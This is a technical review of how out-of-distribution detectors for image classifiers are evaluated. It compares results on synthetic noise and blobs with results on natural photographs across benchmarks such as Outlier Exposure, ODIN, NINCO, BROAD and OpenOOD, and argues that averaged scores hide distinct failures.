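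Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found the same reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in several kinds of density model. They traced it to variance, since house numbers have a similar average colour to CIFAR images but vary less around it. They could make an image more probable by reducing its contrast. Ren and colleagues (2019) attributed the problem to the background, which can largely determine an image's probability while revealing little about the object. They compared the model's probability with that of a second model that had learned mostly background statistics to correct for this. Serrà and colleagues (2020) linked high probability to low complexity. They corrected for complexity using the size of the compressed image file, since plain images are easy to compress.

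The texture result fits these accounts. The AUROC of 69.4% is above chance, but the detector must flag 96.8% of CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of the textures. The 5% of textures with the lowest anomaly scores therefore score below nearly every CIFAR-10 image. These may well be the soft, nearly plain pictures that some textures become at 32 by 32 pixels, though the paper does not identify them.

Outlier Exposure reduces the problem without removing it. For density models, Hendrycks and colleagues used the loss

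$$\max\big\{0,\; N + c(x_{\text{in}}) - c(x_{\text{out}})\big\}$$

where $c$ is an image's negative log-probability and $N$ the number of pixels. The loss is zero only if the outlier costs at least one unit per pixel more than the ID image. After two epochs of this training, the AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%. But the detector still flagged 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images when it caught 95% of the house numbers, down from 98.8%.

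#### Gaussian and Rademacher noise

The density model detects Gaussian noise perfectly but Rademacher noise slightly worse than chance, although both consist of independent random values. Part of the reason is that no density model can, on average, describe random values in fewer bits than their entropy. Clipped Gaussian noise has an entropy of about 7.8 bits per value if its standard deviation is a quarter of the pixel range, and 6.7 if it is half. PixelCNN++ needs only about 2.9 bits per value for CIFAR-10 images, according to the 2017 paper that introduced it, so Gaussian noise is bound to get a lower probability than the photographs. A Rademacher value is one of two equally likely extremes and has an entropy of 1 bit, so a model can assign Rademacher noise a higher or lower probability than the photographs.

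The measured AUROC of 44.2% and FPR95 of 61.4% add up to 105.6%, close to the 100% expected if all noise images took the same number of bits to encode. A typical Rademacher image thus takes about as many bits as an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 3 bits per value, so the model must assign each black or white value a probability of about one in eight.

One possible cause is how PixelCNN++ treats the ends of the brightness scale. It represents each prediction as a blend of smooth curves, and the probability of each of the 256 levels is the area under the blended curve in a slot one level wide. The slots for black and white extend outwards without limit, so they also include the area beyond the range. For a single logistic curve (a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than a normal curve) centred on mid-grey with a scale of 65 levels, the losses are as follows.

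| Value | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey (128) | 0.4% | 8.0 |
| Nearly white (250) | 0.2% | 9.1 |
| White (255), with the tail | 12.4% | 3.0 |
| White (255), without the tail | 0.2% | 9.2 |

A model that made such broad predictions on noise would use about 3 bits to encode each Rademacher value. Without the tails, it would use about 9, and the noise would be as easy to detect as Gaussian noise. The effect of the rule for the end values is therefore large enough to account for the result.

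This match does not prove that the tail effect is the cause. The scale of 65 was picked to produce it, and scales of 40 and 100 would give 4.6 and 2.2 bits. The explanation also requires that the noise reached the model as pure black and white, which the paper does not confirm. The real model blends several curves, so it could instead have learned narrow peaks at black and white from overexposed and very dark photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no explanation, so the tail effect remains a hypothesis. Rescoring the images with the same trained model but without the tails would test it. Rademacher images would need about 6 more bits per value if broad curves are responsible, but only about 1 more if the model has learned narrow peaks centred on the two extremes.

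## Why detectors are tested on both synthetic and natural images

Pixel noise has almost nothing in common with the training photographs, while a photograph of an unfamiliar object differs from them only in its subject. The other kinds of test images fall between these two.

| Family | Natural pixel statistics | Edges | Whole objects | Related classes | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
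| Pixel noise | No | No | No | No | Confidence in an image with no structure |
| Plain colours | No | No | No | No | Accepting a blank image because nothing in it is unusual |
| Blobs | Partly | Yes | No | No | Mistaking an outline for an object |
| Textures | Yes | Some | Rarely | Rarely | Recognising a surface without its object |
| Scenes | Yes | Yes | Yes, several | Sometimes | Relying on background or layout |
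| Other objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Drawing the boundary of a known class too widely |

The 2018 results show that a detector good enough for the bottom row can still fail on the rows above it. Researchers therefore need to test on noise as well as unfamiliar objects.

### One mean over eight test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues summarised each classifier's results with the mean FPR95 over all its test sets. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images that the detector falsely flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. For three of the classifiers, the eight test sets were three synthetic ones (Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise and blobs) and five natural ones (textures, house numbers, two sets of scenes and one of other objects).

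| Classifier | Detector | Mean of three synthetic sets | Mean of five natural sets | Published mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 26.1 | 40.3 | 34.9 |
| | With Outlier Exposure | 0.6 | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 50.4 | 70.0 | 62.7 |
| | With Outlier Exposure | 13.8 | 53.3 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MSP | 67.9 | 65.3 | 66.3 |
| | With Outlier Exposure | 31.5 | 3.5 | 14.0 |

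With Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-10 detector makes almost no errors on synthetic images and some on photographs, while the Tiny ImageNet detector shows the reverse pattern. The CIFAR-10 detector's error on photographs is four times as high as the Tiny ImageNet detector's, a difference hidden by the published means, where CIFAR-10 has the lower error (9.5% versus 14.0%).

The Tiny ImageNet detector has an FPR95 of 0.0% on blobs and over 45% on both kinds of noise, so its average of 31.5% is far from its result on any of the three sets.

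The overall mean also depends on how many noise sets the researchers include. The next table recalculates it for other mixtures, all with Outlier Exposure. The last row assumes a third noise set that is as hard as the average of the first two.

| Sets in the mean | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Five natural sets | 14.9 | 3.5 |
| The same and blobs | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| The same, blobs and Gaussian noise | 10.8 | 9.0 |
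| All eight | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| All eight and a third noise set | 8.5 | 17.7 |

Leaving out just the Rademacher noise set makes the Tiny ImageNet detector look better than the CIFAR-10 one. An extra noise set takes a few lines of code to create and adds little information, because noise images tend to receive similar scores. It still counts as much in the mean across test sets as a set of thousands of texture photographs.

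The choice of score explains part of the Tiny ImageNet result. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the MSP with the score that uses all 200 class probabilities, the mean FPR95 fell from 14.0% to 7.5%, a total of about 52 points over the eight sets. The FPR95 values for the five natural sets summed to only 17.6 points with the MSP, so at least 34 of the 52 points came from the synthetic sets.

A similar calculation gives the opposite answer for CIFAR-10. Training a network with Outlier Exposure from the start, instead of fine-tuning it afterwards, lowered the mean FPR95 from 9.5% to 6.2%, a total reduction of 27 points across the test sets. The fine-tuned network's FPR95 on the synthetic sets added up to only 1.8 points, so at least 25 of the 27 points came from photographs. The two improvements look alike in the published means, which don't show that the first came mostly from noise and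 this one almost entirely from photographs.

### Tuning on the test distribution

A test on outliers should estimate how a detector will handle images its designers did not expect. If the designers choose the detector's settings using the test set, the result measures how well it handles outliers they already knew about. Holding back some images from the same set doesn't solve this, because the held-back images share the peculiarities of the others.

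Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and pixel shift separately for each test set, trying 10 temperatures and 21 shifts. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, they chose a temperature of 1,000 for every set of photographs and a temperature of 1 for both kinds of noise. The shifts they chose ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The seven published results for this network therefore come from six versions of the detector. A working system can use only one version, since nobody can know which kind of outlier will come next.

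Liang and colleagues also chose the settings on one test set and used them on the others, with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution images.

| Test set | DenseNet: tuned on itself | Tuned on noise | Tuned on LSUN crops | Wide ResNet: tuned on itself | Tuned on noise | Tuned on LSUN crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
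| Tiny ImageNet, crops | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 23.4 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 7.5 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.9 |
| LSUN, crops | 8.1 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 21.8 | 29.7 | 21.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 25.6 |
| iSUN, resized | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 21.3 | 22.8 | 28.9 |

They concluded that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. That is true of most choices in this experiment, but tuning on LSUN crops roughly doubles the DenseNet's error on the three resized sets. Noise is better tuning data than these photographs. The black frame around the crops may contribute to the error, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Tiny ImageNet crops had the same frame and needed the same DenseNet settings as the resized sets. CIFAR-100 would have been a harder test of the conclusion, since the best settings there differed much more from set to set.

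#### Validation outliers made from training images

Hendrycks and colleagues did not use the test sets for tuning. Apart from uniform noise, their validation outliers were in-distribution images that they had blended, shuffled, speckled or recoloured. Anyone can make such images for any classifier without looking for outliers. However, a frog with speckles or inverted colours is still a frog, so by the strict definition some of these images are in-distribution. A detector with many settings could learn from them to reject unusual pictures of known classes. This risk was small in 2018, when Hendrycks and colleagues used the validation images to choose a single weight.

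In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues validate detectors on real photographs from categories that do not occur in the test sets. They say that tuning on test samples, as in the ODIN paper, leads to overoptimistic results. They also criticise the first version of their benchmark because its training outliers shared categories with its test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification without anyone noticing. The new validation images are still not entirely independent of the test images, because they come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images.

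### Training on synthetic outliers

Noise worked fairly well for choosing ODIN's two settings, but it fails as training data for a network with millions of weights, as Outlier Exposure showed with noise-distorted images. A noisy photograph of a truck differs from a clean one in its fine grain, so a network can meet the training objective by detecting that grain, without learning anything about unfamiliar objects.

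Hendrycks and colleagues had somewhat more success with generated pictures. Lee and colleagues' method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training data. The GAN makes outliers close to the boundaries between classes while the classifier learns to be unsure about them. Lee and colleagues trained and tuned a new network for every test set. Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained one network for all the test sets and then fine-tuned it on photographs.

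| Classifier | Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 32.3 | 88.1 |
| | With GAN outliers | 37.3 | 89.6 |
| | With GAN outliers, then photographs | 11.8 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| | With GAN outliers | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| | With GAN outliers, then photographs | 49.0 | 77.9 |

The GAN images raised the AUROC by about two points on each classifier, but on CIFAR-10 they also raised the FPR95 by five points. The photographs brought much larger gains. These figures are averages over all test sets, so it is unclear whether the GAN images helped detect noise, photographs or both.

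Transfer between synthetic and natural outliers is uneven. In 2018, training with photographs as outliers improved detection on every noise set, but training with noisy images did not help detect other kinds of outliers. Giving harder photographs more weight in training improved detection of photographs but made the detector slightly worse at detecting noise, a loss that tests on photographs alone would have missed. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that outliers close to the training classes are not necessarily enough to train a detector.

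#### Overlap between training and test outliers

Some of Outlier Exposure's success on photographs may come from the choice of test sets. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that the method was nearly perfect on common small-image tests but struggled with ImageNet-sized ones. Based on distances between images in the network's feature space, they attribute the good results largely to overlap between the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers, which may contain the same kinds of picture even if they share no images. For large-scale tasks, they found it difficult to assemble auxiliary outliers that cover the range of possible changes.

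Synthetic sets partly test this explanation, since a collection of web photographs contains few images like Rademacher noise. The evidence is mixed. Outlier Exposure reduced the FPR95 on Rademacher noise from 47.6% to 0.5% for CIFAR-10, and on a set of icons and emojis from 59.1% to 0.0% for the Places365 classifier. Overlap with photographs can hardly explain either result. For Tiny ImageNet, however, the photographs became easy to detect and the noise did not, which would be expected if the network had mainly learned what the auxiliary photographs look like. Researchers would find it much harder to distinguish these two outcomes using only photographic test sets.

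### The case against synthetic sets

The simplest objection to synthetic test sets is that image classifiers never receive images like Rademacher noise in practice. A detector's low error on such images therefore has no obvious value, and a high error may do no harm.

Many synthetic tests are also too easy to show which detector is better. When Liang and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits, the plain MSP accepted 0.0% of both Gaussian and uniform noise, so ODIN could not improve on it. The two detectors did differ on typeface letters, where the MSP accepted 10.3% and ODIN 8.7%.

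The most serious objection to testing only on synthetic images is that results on noise don't predict results on photographs. With Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-100 classifier has an average FPR95 of 13.8% on the synthetic sets and 53.3% on the natural ones. Someone who saw only the synthetic result would badly overestimate how well the detector works on natural images.

Some known faults can be detected without a neural network. A few lines of code can reject a frame whose pixels all have the same value before it reaches the classifier. A similar check on neighbouring pixels would catch most pixel noise.

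#### What synthetic sets offer in return

Noise is trivial to detect for only some classifiers. Liang and colleagues also trained three networks on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, the MSP accepted at least 98.5% of both kinds of noise, compared with between 80% and 84% of the photographs of those 20 classes. The difference in AUROC is smaller because the noise scores are concentrated just above the threshold.

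Synthetic images are also easy to make. Anyone with the recipe can reproduce the same test, at any size and resolution, without downloading or licensing photographs. The images don't contain partly hidden objects from the classifier's classes, so nobody has to inspect them for ID contamination. They also resemble sensor faults, which partly answers the complaint that they are unrealistic, since a camera can produce black frames and static even if users don't.

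The engineer's check for identical pixels catches a black frame, but only because someone thought of black frames. If the Mahalanobis detector accepts a uniform image because the image's features lie unusually close to the class mean, it may also accept a photo of a foggy window or an overexposed wall, which the check would miss. Nobody has shown that detectors that accept uniform images also tend to accept such photos, but this would be easy to test.

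Synthetic test sets are useful for ruling detectors out but nearly useless for ranking the ones that remain. A detector that fails on black images has a definite fault, however it performs on photographs. But these tests are easy to pass, so passing is very weak evidence that a detector will work on natural images, such as photographs of fur seals or donuts.

### Means, full lists and counts of failures

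Since a pass and a failure carry such different weight, averaging synthetic results with natural ones is a poor way to report them. Suppose that a detector accepts 40% of the outliers in each of NINCO's 64 classes. It also accepts every black, white and grey image but nothing in the other 14 unit tests. The mean over all 81 results is

$$\frac{64 \times 40\% + 3 \times 100\% + 14 \times 0\%}{81} \approx 35\%$$

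Adding the unit tests has lowered the error from 40% to 35%, although the detector failed three of them completely.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave unit tests out of the mean. They separately report how many tests a detector fails at the 10% limit, and say that a strong detector should fail none. For NINCO they report the mean over classes, but they also ask researchers to publish the result for every class, so that readers can look up the outliers that matter for their application.

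Between the mean and the full list they use a curve. For each error rate $x$, it shows the share $F(x)$ of classes on which the detector accepts at most that share of images. The area above the curve is the mean:

$$\text{mean FPR95} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - F(x)\big)\,dx$$

Suppose two hypothetical detectors are tested on ten classes. The first accepts 30% of the images in every class, while the second accepts every image in three classes and none in the other seven. Both have a mean error rate of 30%, but the first detector's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at an error rate of 30%, while the second's starts at 0.7 and stays there until an error rate of 100%. The second detector is the better choice only for a user who doesn't expect images from the three classes it accepts.

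Counting failures gives an error rate of 11% the same weight as one of 100%. With 400 images in a test, chance can also move a result by a percentage point or two, which may turn a pass near the limit into a failure. One fault can count several times. For example, the Mahalanobis detector on the pretrained ConvNeXt fails the black, white and grey tests, probably for the same reason. Publishing the percentages next to the count would address most of these problems.

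The detector that does best on natural images can differ from the one that does best on synthetic images. On NINCO's natural images, relative Mahalanobis distance is the best or nearly the best method for most networks, yet it usually fails several of the synthetic unit tests. Relative cosine, which applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between an image's features and the class means, also beats the MSP on NINCO fairly consistently, and it fails several unit tests on only seven of 26 networks. A team whose camera might go dark has a reason to choose relative cosine, while a team that already filters out blank frames might choose relative Mahalanobis distance. Separate scores let each team choose a detector based on the images it expects, which a single combined score would not.

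Researchers who want a single number could average within each family first and then across families. An extra noise set would then change the result less, but they would still have to decide how much each family should count. With equal weight for synthetic and natural sets, the 2018 means with Outlier Exposure become 7.7% for CIFAR-10 and 17.5% for Tiny ImageNet, a wider gap than in the published figures.

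### BROAD and five kinds of unexpected image

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, in *Expecting The Unexpected*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested whether good results transfer over a wider range of images. Their benchmark, BROAD, has ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and twelve test sets in five groups:

- unfamiliar classes, from the iNaturalist plants, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O
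- adversarial images, which are photographs with small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier
- pictures of ImageNet classes generated by two models, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion
- photographs with strong blur, added Gaussian noise, snow or extra brightness
- photographs that show two known classes at once

Only the first group is OOD in the sense of showing none of the classifier's classes. BROAD uses the term for any input that differs from the training data in a way that might matter. Its "synthetic" images are meant to look like real photographs, unlike noise and blobs.

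The table gives AUROCs for two Mahalanobis detectors applied to a vision transformer. One uses only the last layer, and the other averages the distances from all layers.

| Detector | Unfamiliar classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two known classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
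| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Detectors that do well on unfamiliar classes don't reliably do well on other kinds of out-of-distribution images. Four of the five existing detectors that do best on unfamiliar classes have an AUROC of about 61% or less on adversarial images. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector is the best of the 17 existing detectors on adversarial and corrupted images, but it scores a photograph of two known objects as more normal than an ordinary ImageNet photograph about three times in four.

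The average is again sensitive to which tests are included. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector ranks tenth of the 17, but without the images of two known classes, its average would rise to 85.7% and it would rank first. BROAD averages within each group before averaging across groups, so unequal numbers of test sets do not cause this sensitivity.

A control set supports the idea that the second object causes the difficulty. Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected similar photographs that each contained only one of the chosen classes, and every existing detector performed close to chance on them. Differences in photographic style between the two sources therefore explain little of the difficulty.

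#### Whether to flag a snowy photograph

A high score on corrupted images isn't necessarily good. In BROAD, a detector scores higher for flagging a photograph of a dog in heavy artificial snow. Zhang and colleagues count flagging a blurry dog as an error, because the image still shows a dog. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector, which scored 95.6% on corrupted images, would probably do very well on BROAD and poorly on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

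Guille-Escuret and colleagues partly avoid the dispute with a second test, in which the detector must separate corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong from clean images it gets right. The detectors' ranking stays much the same. Wang, Vaze and Han propose a metric called outlier-aware accuracy to account for the same conflict between tolerating a change in the images and detecting it. Noise and blobs do not raise this problem, because they have no correct label.

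#### Combining several scores

The ensemble in the table treats the scores that eight detectors give an image as a list of eight numbers. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fit a mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions to the lists from ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly, and flag an image if its list is improbable under that mixture. They chose the detectors and the number of distributions without using any outliers, so none of the five groups influenced those choices.

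On the transformer, the ensemble's average is 6.9 points above the best single detector's. On a ResNet-50, the paper's text gives a gain of 4.0 points, but its results include a detector called SHE at 71.9%, which reduces the gain to 1.9 points. The full ensemble needs up to 14 passes through the network. A faster version needs only 19% to 25% more computation than one pass and averages 82.7% on the transformer and 72.3% on the ResNet-50.

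A mixture of this kind can flag scores that are unusually high or low. In principle, it could catch a black image whose Mahalanobis distance is unusually small, which the ordinary detector accepts because the distance is small. BROAD contains no blank images, so its results don't show whether this works.

### Benchmarks with and without synthetic sets

Recent benchmarks differ in whether they include synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues supply 17 unit tests of synthetic images alongside NINCO, partly because a camera fault could produce such images in use. BROAD includes photographs with added noise, but no images of pure noise, plain colours or blobs. Wang, Vaze and Han use six sets of photographs and no synthetic sets in their standard CIFAR-10 tests.

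OpenOOD v1.5 does not test any of its classifiers on noise or blobs. Zhang and colleagues take their outliers from public datasets whose categories are not among the classifier's own, and noise does not fit that rule well because it has no category. The 2025 CIFAR-10 evaluation of LogitGap, a newer detector, uses the same six test sets as OpenOOD, so it also leaves out noise and blobs.

Wang, Vaze and Han want to separate a change of class from a change in appearance, and they criticise tests such as Places against ImageNet because both change at once. They don't apply this criticism to noise, but it could count against noise too. With Gaussian noise, everything changes at once, so a correct detection doesn't show which difference the detector responded to.

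This is a good reason to keep noise out of a test of how well detectors recognise new classes, but leaving it out of the whole evaluation can hide other failures. ViM clearly beats the MSP on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets for ImageNet, but someone who chose it from the OpenOOD results alone would not know that it fails several unit tests on most networks and accepts every black image on some.
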